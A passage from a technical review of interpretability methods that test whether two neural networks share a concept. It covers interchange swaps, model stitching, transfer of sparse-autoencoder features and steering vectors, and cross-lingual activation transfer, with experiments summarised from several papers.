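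MAS could correct the minus sign, because its alignment map can flip a coordinate. If the sender instead stored S³ and its later layers took the cube root, DAS would again find an IIA of 1.00, but no single scale could turn S³ into S for every input. A scale of 0.04 correctly turns 125 into 5, but it turns 8 into 0.32 instead of 2. The two networks would use the same variable in the same role, but a scaled rotation could not convert one network's code into the other's.

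When two networks encode the same variable differently, an experimenter can translate between them through the high-level model. The function τ maps the sender's activation to the value S = 5. The experimenter then finds a receiver run in which S = 5 and copies the activation from that run into the run being tested. If both alignments are exact, the receiver gives the predicted answer. But this method transfers only the value 5, without any other information at the sender's site. In BERT, the subspace that passed the test for entailment held the identities of two words. Another network could pass the same test while storing only whether the first word entails the second, and this method would treat the two representations as equivalent.

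Separate alignment suits questions about the algorithm, such as whether two networks both compute S before adding T. Swaps between networks are needed when the two networks must also encode the concept in the same way, as when a monitor reads one network's concept using another network's directions, or when a reward is defined on such a reading.

### Swapping counts between small networks

Grant tested MAS on networks that solve simple number tasks. Each sequence shows between 1 and 20 objects, then a trigger token. The network must then produce the right number of responses and an end token.

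| Task | Rule for the number of responses | After five objects |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Object | The number of objects | 5 |
| Same-Object | The number of objects, with one token type for both objects and responses | 5 |
| Modulo | The remainder after dividing by 4 | 1 |
| Rounding | The nearest multiple of 3 | 6 |

The networks were GRUs and LSTMs, which are both recurrent, and two-layer transformers. Grant trained two networks for each variant of a task from different random starting weights until they exceeded 99.99 percent accuracy on both training and validation data, then froze them. During the transformers' training, a fifth of the tokens shown before the trigger were blanks that did not count as objects, so that a transformer could not work out the number of objects from the trigger's position in the sequence.

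The main variable was the count, the number of objects seen minus the number of responses given. Swaps took place at random points in the sequences, so a count from one run's response phase could replace the count in another run while objects were still appearing. If the swap sets the count to 4 and three more objects follow, the network should give seven responses and stop. A trial passes only if every predictable token after the swap is correct, so a network that stops one response too early fails.

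Grant also swapped a variable that includes everything relevant to behaviour, and this succeeded between recurrent networks that differed only in their starting weights. Swaps of the count alone succeeded between two GRUs trained on the Multi-Object task, but failed whenever one of the pair was a Same-Object GRU. Both kinds of network solve their tasks almost perfectly, so accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

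For transformers, by contrast, an earlier version of Grant's paper reports an IIA of only 0.087 for swaps of activations after the first layer. A swap that did nothing would still pass whenever the base and source counts were equal, so 0.087 is close to no transfer. Yet the same layer in a pair of transformers scored 0.78 on representational similarity analysis and 0.96 on centred kernel alignment. Transfer from recurrent networks into transformers was also low.

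The transformers scored so low because they do not keep a running count. A recurrent network must carry everything it needs in its state, but a transformer can read every earlier token and recompute the answer at each step. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, prove that transformers with too few attention layers, the layers that gather information from earlier tokens, must solve such tasks this way. If an experimenter changes the activations at one token, the transformer recounts the original objects at the next step.

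MAS could swap a variable in the transformers' embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The variable was the latest token's effect on the count, which is +1 for an object and −1 for a response, and the IIA was 0.961. Representational similarity analysis gave a lower score than MAS for the embeddings and a higher one for the later activations. A network that recounts at every step can still have a stable representation of what each token contributes, although it has no stored total to replace.

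Both transformers probably recounted, which may explain their similar activations. Their score of 0.087 rules out only a running total that can be swapped at a single token, not a shared algorithm. To test networks that recount, Grant also describes a stepwise version of MAS, which swaps the subspace at every token from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point. The receiver then uses the sender's values when it attends to any of those tokens.

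For the modulo and rounding tasks, DAS finds one number variable in each network, as it does for plain counting, but MAS found that the number codes differed between the tasks. These networks therefore resemble the sender that stored −S, except that they were trained and MAS should be able to correct a change of sign. MAS allowed only scaled rotations, so it may have missed a more complicated translation between the codes.

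Another experiment used GRUs that did arithmetic. Their input gave the number of operations to perform and a starting value, followed by additions and subtractions with the running result after each one, as in "3 4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18, − 5 = 13". MAS aligned both the number of operations remaining and the running result well between arithmetic networks. It also aligned the count in the Multi-Object GRUs with the number of operations remaining, but the count matched the running result less well.

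The mismatch could have come from the range of values, since the number of remaining operations only goes up to 10, while the running result goes up to 20. Grant repeated the comparison using only running results from 1 to 10. The score rose considerably but stayed below the score for remaining operations. This fits the hypothesis that the networks have one code for quantities that change by one at each step and another for quantities that can change by any amount. It also shows why a map between number variables needs a test for each variable, since a map from the count to the running result would pair two numbers with different codes.

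These networks are tiny compared with language models, and a short program can compute the answers to their tasks. Grant presents them as a proof of principle, and also applies MAS to language models fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. For cases where one network, such as a brain, can be recorded but not altered, Grant adds a loss that pulls each swapped state towards a recorded state with the desired values.

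### Training a student to agree under swaps

DAS and MAS adjust the map between fixed networks. One can also fix the map and adjust one network until it agrees with the other under swaps. Wu and colleagues did this in *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021), which builds on distillation, a method that trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher. Ordinary distillation, as in the DistilBERT model they started from, trains the student on the language task while bringing its outputs and some of its activations closer to the teacher's. Wu and colleagues chose an alignment between groups of neurons in the two networks, made the same swap in each using the same base and source inputs, and trained the student to match the teacher's output after the swap. In one variant, they also trained the student to bring its swapped activations closer to the teacher's.

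In this training, the teacher replaces the high-level model because its output after a swap provides the label, and nobody has to name the variable. Each network swaps its own activations, so the student can match the teacher even if it couldn't use the teacher's activations directly. The same is true of two networks aligned separately to one high-level model. Because the student is trained to agree with the teacher on these swaps, their agreement is no evidence that an ordinarily trained student would have come to share the teacher's causal structure. Swaps held out of training could still show how far the agreement extends.

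Some later work called causal distillation does not swap internal states. *Learning to Focus* (2025) masks tokens in an instruction that may mislead the student, then trains the student to match the teacher's outputs on both the original and the masked instructions, with a weight λ balancing the two. This can teach the student which parts of an instruction to ignore, but because it constrains only the outputs, the student could match them through quite different internal steps. Grant suggests using methods like MAS to constrain a model's internals during training, for example to keep them non-toxic, which is closer to the original idea.

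## What does a successful swap show that low stitching loss does not?

A map can stitch two networks together perfectly and still give every concept the wrong value. In the adding networks, the sender holds S and T in separate neurons, and the receiver, after a rotation, also has one coordinate for each. The correct map sends (S, T) to (S, T). A map that sends (S, T) to (S + T, 0) also stitches perfectly, but it puts the whole total where the receiver keeps S and zero where it keeps T.

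On the source input (2, 3, 2), the sender holds (5, 2), and the bad map turns this into (7, 0). The receiver's neurons then hold 4.2 and 5.6 instead of the 1.4 and 5.2 that the receiver would compute from this input on its own, but it still outputs the correct answer, 7. The output is correct on every input because (S + T) + 0 is always S + T. The stitching loss, which measures how far the joined network's outputs are from the correct ones, is therefore zero.

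Suppose we swap only S into a run on the base input (1, 1, 4), where the receiver has S = 2 and T = 4. The predicted output is 5 + 4 = 9. The bad map delivers 7 as the value of S and the receiver keeps its own T, so the output is 7 + 4 = 11. The extra 2 is the source's T, which the map added to S.

Limiting the map to rotations and reflections does not remove the problem, because a reflection can exchange S and T.

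| Map from the sender's (S, T) | Source state (5, 2) becomes | Output after stitching | Value written for S | Output after swapping S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (S, T) | (5, 2) | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| (S + T, 0) | (7, 0) | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| (T, S) | (2, 5) | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Every map of the form (pS + qT, (1 − p)S + (1 − q)T) has zero stitching loss, because its two entries always add up to S + T. After a swap of S, the receiver's output is pS + qT from the source plus T from the base, which matches the prediction on every pair only if p = 1 and q = 0. So only one of these infinitely many maps passes the swap test.

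### Replacing the whole state

A successful swap shows that the mapped value combines correctly with values the receiver computed from a different input, since a swap keeps the rest of the base run. Low stitching loss does not show this, because stitching replaces the receiver's whole state and leaves nothing from its own run to conflict with the map's output. The map only has to produce one of the usually many states from which the later layers give the right answer.

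The two tests also require different answers. In stitching, the correct answer is always the answer to the sender's input. In the swap above, the correct answer is 9, while on their own the source run gives 7 and the base run gives 6. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables inside networks, calls this kind of prediction a "base-specific counterfactual".

Input pairs can be chosen so that transferring an intermediate value and copying the source run's answer would produce different outputs. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) describes such a test within a single language model that works through problems in two steps. In one pair, the base run has an intermediate value of 2 and then adds 3, while the source run has an intermediate value of 12 and ends with the answer 11. Swapping the intermediate value should give 12 + 3 = 15, whereas copying the source's answer would give 11. The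 experiment tried 16 pairs at eight depths and three token positions. None of the 384 swaps gave the predicted answer, although some changed the output. Counting any change as a success would have led to the unsupported conclusion that the model had a reusable intermediate value.

Within a single network, replacing the whole state cannot fail. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying every position of one layer from the source run has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, provided that the two inputs have the same length and each layer reads only from the one before it. This holds whatever the network computes, so a successful whole-state swap cannot support any particular account of the computation. Between two networks, the swap can fail because someone has to find a map that works, but success is still little evidence about the parts of the state.

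Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work out what a perfect stitch does imply. Let Z₁ be the sender's state, Z₂ the receiver's and Y the correct answer to the task. If the receiver's later layers are the best possible predictor of Y from Z₂, and the stitch can be any function, then a perfect stitch exists exactly when

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0.

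The left-hand side is the information that Z₂ gives about Y to someone who already knows Z₁. A perfect stitch therefore means that the sender has all of the receiver's information about the answer. It does not show whether the sender has the receiver's information that the answer does not reveal, or whether the receiver has all of the sender's information about the answer, so Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching both ways. They also prove that if two networks match on a detailed task, they match on any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed ones, but the reverse need not hold.

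Zero stitching loss in both directions would not show that both adding networks compute S. Suppose a different sender stores only the total U = S + T and never computes S. One stitch maps U to (U, 0) and another maps (S, T) to S + T. Both have zero loss because they preserve the sum, which is all the task requires.

Swaps reveal the difference with any map. The source inputs (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 0) both give U = 7, so any map from U writes the same value for both. But their values of S are 5 and 7, so the predicted outputs on a base with T = 4 are 9 and 11. Since the same written value can't produce both outputs on the same base, at least one of the two swaps must fail.

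### Colours, noise and birdsong

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) produced failures of this kind in trained image networks. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Some of their networks learned to classify by shape and others by colour. They then stitched pairs of these networks together with a small linear layer.

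In the first experiment, each digit always had the same background colour, so colour or shape alone was enough to identify it. Every sender that Smith and colleagues tried, including one that classified by colour and ignored shape, could be stitched into a network that classified by shape. The joined networks were more accurate than the shape network on its own. By the usual standard, the colour network and the shape network were compatible at every layer tested.

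The colour network might pass on traces of the shape, which the stitch could recover, so Smith and colleagues removed the shapes. They trained a sender on plain coloured images, joined it to a network trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch on the plain coloured images. The digit network had scored 99.0 percent on its own task. The joined network scored 100 percent at all five places where they made the join, although no test image contained a digit.

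Another experiment used no sender network. It replaced the sender's activations with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class. This noise also stitched successfully into a digit network. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, noise reached 96.6 percent accuracy at the third block of layers and 100 percent at deeper blocks. The network's accuracy on real photographs was 76.1 percent. At the first two blocks, accuracy with noise stayed below 5 percent.

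The same happened with networks for different senses. Smith and colleagues fed photographs from ten ImageNet classes through an ImageNet network and on into the final layer of a network that recognises birds by their songs. The combination classified 88.4 percent of the photographs correctly, while the birdsong network alone scored 78.0 percent on birdsong recordings. Joining the networks at earlier layers gave lower accuracy, down to 15.4 percent at the first block.

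The experiment most directly parallel to the exchanged S and T used only one network. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but moved every label up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. At the later layers, the stitched network was as accurate as the original. The classifier must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, so the stitch had converted one value of the concept into another.

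Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the activations already fall into separate clusters. A linear map can send ten linearly independent vectors to any ten targets, so once each class has its own tight cluster, the stitch only has to move each cluster to where the receiver's later layers assign it the right class. Accuracy fell when the researchers spread the noise more widely around the cluster centres, as this explanation predicts.

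Smith and colleagues acknowledge that training a stitch on a task the receiver never learned is not standard practice. They did it to rule out traces of the receiver's cue. Their first experiment followed the standard procedure but did not rule out those traces, so each experiment addresses the other's weakness. The results also do not show that any two networks can be stitched together successfully. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, which had learned to rely on shape, reached at most 49.2 percent when stitched to the ordinary ImageNet network. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) reports as background knowledge that successful stitching does not establish shared information, citing Smith and colleagues' study as part of the evidence.

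A badly designed swap would also have failed to tell the colour network from the shape network. Suppose the swapped variable is the class, and every digit has its own colour. The predicted output is then the source's answer, as with the complete-sum hypothesis about GPT-2. Colour and shape agree on every image, so a value read from the colour network would produce the right answer in the shape network. To distinguish them, an experimenter needs images whose colour and shape indicate different digits, and a high-level model that specifies which of the two determines the answer. Swaps are a stricter test than stitching only when the variable contains less than the whole answer, or when the inputs distinguish it from alternative variables.

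### Reading from the sender's null space

Grant compared stitching with DAS and MAS on the recurrent networks that count objects, measuring how many dimensions of the 128-dimensional state each method needed. The variable was everything relevant to behaviour rather than a single concept. DAS and MAS could compress the behaviour into about four dimensions, while stitching was nearly perfect with a rank-2 map, which can write along only two directions.

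It would be natural to conclude that stitching had found a more compact description of what the networks do. Grant's derivation suggests otherwise. Let Q₁ and Q₂ re-express the two networks' states so that the coordinates relevant to behaviour come first, followed by the rest. A stitch W turns the sender's activations h₁ into Wh₁, so in the new coordinates it acts as

z₂ = Xz₁, with X = Q₂WQ₁⁻¹.

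If the receiver's relevant part is a single number, the stitch sets it to Σₖ X₁ₖz₁⁽ᵏ⁾, a weighted sum of all the sender's coordinates. Training does not push the weights on the sender's irrelevant coordinates towards zero, so the stitch can read from the sender's behavioural null space, the directions in which the sender's activations can change without changing its output.

Suppose the adding sender has a third neuron that holds a leftover copy of S + T, which its later layers ignore. A stitch could reach zero loss by reading only that neuron and mapping its value to (S + T, 0), even though changing the neuron would not affect the sender's behavior. MAS discourages this by training on swaps within the sender.

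Grant gives another reason why stitching needs so few dimensions. Stitching overwrites the receiver's entire state, so it can use one adequate state for each outcome and ignore how the states that lead to that outcome normally vary. A swap replaces only some coordinates and leaves the rest at their base values. If the old count is spread over four directions and a swap overwrites only two, part of the old count remains, and the receiver may respond to a mixture of the old and new counts.

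Grant scored stitching only in the direction in which the map was trained, but scored MAS by the worst of its four directions, so some of the gap between them may come from the stricter scoring. MAS is also not guaranteed to exclude all irrelevant activity. Its advantage over stitching depends on keeping the aligned subspace small. If the subspace fills the whole state, the two rotations combine into a single map from one network to the other, and MAS becomes equivalent to stitching.

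### Can stitching be repaired?

Researchers had noticed odd stitching results before Smith and colleagues explained some of them. In *Model Stitching* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues reported that late layers of one small image network could be joined to much earlier layers of another and the combined network would still have high accuracy, even though the layers should have different functions.

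*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2025) attributes such results to task loss matching, the usual method of training the stitch on the task's correct answers. Direct matching instead fits the stitch to the receiver's own activations on the same input. In the adding networks, direct matching would reject both bad maps, since the receiver's own state on the source input is (5, 2), and neither (7, 0) nor (2, 5) is close to it.

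Balogh and Jelasity tested the two methods on ResNet-18 and small vision transformer image classifiers, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, they found the layer that stitched to it best. Within one network this should be the layer itself, and between two networks of the same design it should be the layer at the same depth. The table gives the percentage of layers that each method matched correctly.

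| | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 8 |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the stitch produced activations that the receiver would never produce, so they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its natural activations from unusual ones. With task loss matching, the detectors could almost completely separate most of the stitched activations from natural ones. With direct matching, stitches that worked well produced activations that the detectors could not distinguish from natural ones. But for two separately trained transformers, even direct matching was barely better than guessing.

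If direct matching fits perfectly, the translated value is exactly what the receiver would have computed from the source input, so a swap between the networks is equivalent to a swap within the receiver. A perfect fit would therefore guarantee that the translation preserves S. It would not show that the sender uses S, because the map could read from the sender's null space. In practice the fit is imperfect, so S may be distorted.

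Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, also check which differences between inputs the networks ignore. They start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the join almost match those for a real photograph. The receiver may still respond quite differently to the two images. The researchers train the stitch on the artificial images to reproduce the receiver's own responses to those images, then test it on real photographs. If the two networks ignore different things, the receiver's responses to the artificial images will not suit the matching photographs, and the stitch will do badly on real photographs.

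They joined four senders to one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how often the result agreed with the receiver's own predictions.

- The receiver itself.
- A network trained in the same way from different starting weights.
- A network that had learned most of its layers without labels.
- A network trained on images in which a coloured pixel gave away the class.

Ordinary stitching gave high similarity in the deep layers for all four networks. With the artificial images, similarity fell more sharply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and it soon dropped to chance for the network that relied on the pixel.

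Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested whether a stitch would exploit a cue that neither network had met in training, by adding pixels that marked the class to the images used to train and test the stitch. Ordinary stitches used the cue, while those trained on the artificial images mostly did not. The method also found differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image that cause errors), although earlier stitching studies had reported that the two kinds were similar. The method depends on comparing the receiver with itself, so it cannot repair stitches trained only on the correct labels. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that nobody has an independent measure of true functional similarity, so they judged the method by whether its results matched reasonable expectations. They tested it only on image classifiers.

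This repairs the failure that Smith and colleagues found, but not the one in the adding networks. In those networks, the sender and the receiver both respond to S and T, so two inputs that the sender represents identically have the same S and T and get the same answer from the receiver. If the training target is the receiver's output, the map to (S + T, 0) still has zero loss, on artificial inputs as well as real ones. Direct matching would detect the error, and Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested a version that combines the two ideas. But both repairs compare whole states, so testing whether the map carries S across separately from T still requires changing S while keeping T fixed.

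Stitching remains useful for questions about the whole state. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) compares two networks that identify which particles produced the sprays of debris in a collider. Their centred kernel alignment, a measure of similarity, rose from 0.76 to 0.93 with depth, but the stitched network hardly improved, and its rejection of unwanted events stayed at less than half that of the receiving network. Judged by similarity alone, the two networks would have seemed to become more interchangeable with depth.

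Balogh and Jelasity accept a failed stitch trained on task loss as evidence that two representations are not functionally similar, because task loss matching tends to overstate similarity. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because a stitch can also fail when training has not found a good map, as happened with the image models that Mai and colleagues joined. A failed stitch is therefore stronger evidence of dissimilarity if several training methods have failed.

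### What agreement under swaps establishes

Suppose swaps of S from the sender into the receiver succeed on every held-out pair, including pairs where T differs between the base and the source. The receiver's answer then combines the source's S with the base's T, an answer that neither run would give on its own. The maps to (S + T, 0) and (T, S) could not have produced these answers, nor could a sender that stored only the total.

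A successful swap is evidence because the output matches the prediction, and a larger change in the output would not make that evidence stronger. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions learned by DAS often move a language model's output further than copying the whole state does, largely because the usual training objective rewards bigger effects. If the prediction is 9, an output of 11 is a failure, even though it is further from the base run's 6.

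A successful swap shows that writing the sender's value into the tested site, while keeping the rest of the receiver's state, is enough to produce the change that the high-level model predicts on inputs like those tested. It does not show that the value is necessary, since the receiver may hold other copies, or that the receiver normally relies on that site. If only 90 percent of the swaps succeed, the claim covers only those pairs. Successful swaps in the opposite direction support the same claim about the sender's site, which a stitch into the receiver does not test.

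## What happened when concepts were moved between language models?

When Grant's networks count objects, a short rule gives the exact output that each swap should produce. Nobody has such a rule for most of what a language model does, so researchers who move concepts between language models have tended to use looser criteria, such as whether the receiver's text shifts towards a topic. Meeting these criteria is weaker evidence that a concept has kept its causal role.

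### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that splits a model's activations into thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active on any token. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in the activations and another for rebuilding the activations. Training an autoencoder for a large model takes a lot of compute, so in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to reuse one from a smaller model.

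They worked with pairs from the same family: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each pair they trained an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from the smaller model's activations to the larger one's, and a second map back. They trained each map to reproduce the other model's activations on internet text, with a penalty that pushed the two maps to undo each other. To use the small model's autoencoder on the large model, one maps the large model's activations into the small model's space, applies the autoencoder, and maps the result back. Because both maps are affine, these steps are equivalent to a single new autoencoder for the large model.

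Chen and colleagues first checked the maps by using them to stitch each smaller model into the larger one and measuring the loss on predicting the next token, where a lower loss is better.

| Pair | Larger model alone | Smaller model alone | Smaller joined to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 3.28 |

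They take the losses as support for the view that models trained on the same data share features. But no joined model performs better than the smaller model alone, and the joined Pythia and Gemma models perform clearly worse.

The transferred autoencoders did better than random ones and worse than ones trained on the larger model. For Gemma, they left 21 to 42 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained, partly because a transferred autoencoder can only use as many dimensions as the smaller model has. On Pythia, continuing to train a transferred autoencoder reached a high standard of reconstruction with 30 to 50 percent less computation than starting from scratch. A probe trained on Pythia-70M also worked about as well on translated activations from Pythia-160M as the larger model's own probe. These experiments tested how well activations could be reconstructed or read, but didn't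 test how the larger model uses a feature.

To get closer to measuring how the models use each feature, Chen and colleagues multiplied the feature's activation by how strongly its direction favours the token that came next, then correlated the result between the original feature and its transferred copy. Features tied to sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning transferred either well or hardly at all. The measure is a correlation, and it counts only a feature's direct effect on the output, so it misses any effects through later layers.

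The researchers did intervene in one experiment. In GPT-2 small, they found a feature that switches off a later attention head by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. When they removed the transferred feature's contribution to one head in GPT-2 medium, that head attended less to the marker, as expected from the feature's role in GPT-2 small. This is the best evidence in the study that a feature kept its causal role. However, the researchers had to find a head that showed the effect, and the same feature had the opposite effect elsewhere in GPT-2 medium. They also removed the feature rather than giving it a value from another input, so the experiment tested only one part of its role.

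### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a chosen direction while it runs. Chen and colleagues took the average difference between a Gemma model's activations on text in another language and on English text, mapped that direction to a second Gemma model, and set the activation along it to the level typical of that language. They then counted how many of the second model's answers to 163 prompts were in that language, though no prompt asked for it. The mapped direction worked about as well as the second model's own direction for some languages but barely worked for others. It worked better for more common languages. Steering the model to follow formatting instructions gave weaker results.

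According to Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Bello et al. and Oozeer et al. (both 2025) used affine maps and autoencoders to transfer steering vectors between model sizes and families, and studies of this kind judge a vector by the behaviour it produces in the receiving model.

Such experiments are causal, since the experimenter changes the activations and observes the effect, but they provide weaker evidence than a swap. In the adding network, for example, the base input (1, 1, 4) gives neuron values of (−2, 4) and an output of 6. Suppose an experimenter thinks the direction (0.6, 0.8) carries S, pushes the state 3 units along it and sees the output rise to 9. Pushing 3 units along (−0.8, 0.6), the direction for T, also gives 9, so both directions pass if the test is only whether the output rises. A swap tells them apart because the source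 run determines the size of the change. With the source input (2, 3, 2), copying the value along T's direction replaces 4 with 2 and gives an output of 4, while copying the value along a direction that carried S would give 9.

Steering experiments usually have no such constraint on the size of the push, so the experimenter can increase it until something happens. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, none of the swaps gave the predicted answer, but 13 changed the model's answer, which a steering criterion could have counted as effects. On average, the swaps made the original answer less likely without clearly raising the probability of the predicted one.

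To control for differences in strength, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. They moved both probes and steering vectors between an 8B Llama, a 9B Qwen and a 12B Gemma model for two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. They fitted affine maps between the models in both directions on 12,800 neutral texts. A steering vector is a shift in the sender's state, so the map from sender to receiver carries it across. A probe w is a rule for scoring sender states, so applying it to a receiver state h requires first translating h back with the reverse map M. The resulting score is wᵀMh, which equals the score of h along the direction Mᵀw, so the transpose of the reverse map converts the sender's probe into a receiver probe.

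The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the receiver's own probes. The transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the receiver's own vectors. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they kept a smaller share than the probes did. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the receivers' own probes were close to the maximum AUC, which compresses differences. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent, a larger share than the vectors in nine comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the truth and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. Even so, the pattern fits the distinction between decoding a concept and using it, and decoding seems to survive transfer more reliably.

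Whether a steering vector needs a map to work in another model depends on how closely related the two models are. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained steering vectors that improved a model's mathematics and copied them unchanged into other versions of the same base model, such as the plain, instruction-tuned and mathematical Qwen2.5-7B. In most cases the second model kept a meaningful part of the gain, apparently because fine-tuning had left the coordinates mostly in place. Models trained separately do not share coordinates in this way. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a steering vector from one training run of Pythia-70M has the reverse effect in another run, and fitting a rotation between the two runs and applying it to the vector first corrects this.

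A mapped vector can steer the receiving model even when it only modestly resembles that model's own vector for the concept. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports this for emotion vectors moved between models that process images and text. In pairs that included Ministral-3, the two models' own vectors were almost perpendicular, but maps fitted on neutral faces or on 3,000 general photographs restored the selective steering effect. Injecting the negative of a vector reversed the response, which is stronger evidence than an effect in one direction, because a vector that merely disrupts the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects. Similarity to the receiving model's own vector is therefore a poor substitute for a causal test, and a steering effect is equally poor evidence that the two models encode the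 concept alike.

In *VERS* (2026), steering transferred between models in the Qwen3 family much better than a detailed reading of their activations did. The researchers mapped a direction linearly from a 1.7B model to larger ones, up to 235B. Steering with it, at a strength tuned for each model, shortened the reasoning and reduced the paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested. They also tried to reuse a tool that describes the small model's activations in words and rebuilds the activations from the description. On the two larger models tested, the rebuilt activations captured only 33 to 39 percent of the variation, against 63 percent on the small model.

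### Facts between languages

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, came closest to a swap with a predicted answer. They used small transformers, each trained on text in a single language, and an audit found at most 0.1 percent English in the non-English models' training data. They fitted a rotation for each layer on translated sentence pairs, then applied the rotations to a different task without further training.

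The experimenters give the English model the prompt "The capital of France is" and record its activations at the last token of the country's name. They then give the German model the same kind of sentence about another country and replace its activations at that country's token with the rotated English ones, in every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. If the rotation correctly maps the country from one model to the other, the German model's prediction should shift towards "Paris". The experiment used 30 countries, which give 870 ordered pairs, and five receiving languages.

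| Source of the inserted activations | Swaps that made the predicted capital more likely |
|---|---|
| The receiving model itself, on the source country | 76 to 98 percent |
| The English model, rotated | 66 to 85 percent |
| The English model, not rotated | Below 50 percent |
| Random activations with the English model's statistics | About 50 percent |

The within-model swaps give an upper limit on what any map could achieve, and the rotation recovered most of it. Zhou and colleagues counted a swap as a success if it made the new capital more likely at all, even if the model would still answer with the old one. This is a weaker criterion than flipping the prediction, which is how they describe the result. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language, partly to maximise the rotation's score. For German, the score was 85 percent at the best starting layer and 80 percent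 at a fixed one.

The swap also cannot show whether the rotation carried over the country or the answer, because both sentences ask for a capital. The predicted answer is therefore the one the English model would have given on its own input. By the time that model reaches "France", it has already read "The capital of" and may have begun to retrieve "Paris". A better test would move a country from a sentence about capitals into one about continents and check whether the receiving model names the continent. Zhou and colleagues tested seven kinds of fact, including continents, but always asked the same kind of question in both sentences.

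Zhou and colleagues also tried affine maps, which reproduced the receiver's activations more accurately than the rotations did. These maps raised the predicted capital's probability, but they also raised the old capital's, often by more, because they made the inserted activations too large. A test of only the predicted capital's probability would have missed this problem, which Zhou and colleagues noticed only when they compared the two capitals. They left the affine maps out of their main results.

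### Toxic and non-toxic models

Grant applied MAS to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small language model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model. Grant fine-tuned three copies on toxic text and three on non-toxic text, varying the random seed. The toxic text included abusive comments, attempts to make chatbots break their rules, and the answers people had liked less when comparing pairs. Each model then continued 1,000 short passages, and Grant recorded its activations and the tokens it generated.

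For a swap, Grant picked a passage from each of two models and a position in the text, then ran the stepwise version of MAS up to that position. The receiver was supposed to continue with the tokens the sender had generated. The score was the share of tokens it got right in the worst of the four directions.

Pairs of toxic models scored higher than pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic model, but pairs of non-toxic models did not score significantly higher than the mixed pairs. Comparing a model with a known toxic one might therefore help to identify it as toxic, but comparing it with a known non-toxic one would be of little use.

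The predicted output for every swap is the sender's own continuation. Nobody identified a variable for toxicity, gave it a new value and worked out what should change while the topic and grammar stayed the same. As with the complete-sum hypothesis about GPT-2, the test can succeed by moving everything relevant at once. The toxic models could also have matched each other because of shared vocabulary or style from their training data. Grant presents the experiment as a proof of principle. It shows that the similarity score responds to this kind of fine-tuning, but not that a concept of toxicity has the same causal role in two models.

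### A close map that the receiver could not use

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether a linear map could transfer an intermediate state of reasoning from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Both models received the same question, which required combining several facts from a short passage. The map translated activations from about two thirds of the way through Pythia-160M's layers to the same relative depth in Pythia-410M. The two models split text into identical tokens, so each translated activation had a matching token position in Pythia-410M.

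The map was excellent by the usual measure, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between translated and real receiver activations. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Zhang and Xin then ran the receiver on 396 held-out questions and counted the answers that contained the correct word or phrase.

| What the receiver's layer held | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
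| Its own activations, untouched | 8.84 |
| Its own activations, taken out and put back | 8.84 |
| Its own activations plus a small translated vector | 9.26 |
| A blend with weight 0.3 on the translated activations | 4.88 |
| Translated activations only | 0.25 |
| Translated activations, rescaled to the receiver's length | 0.76 |
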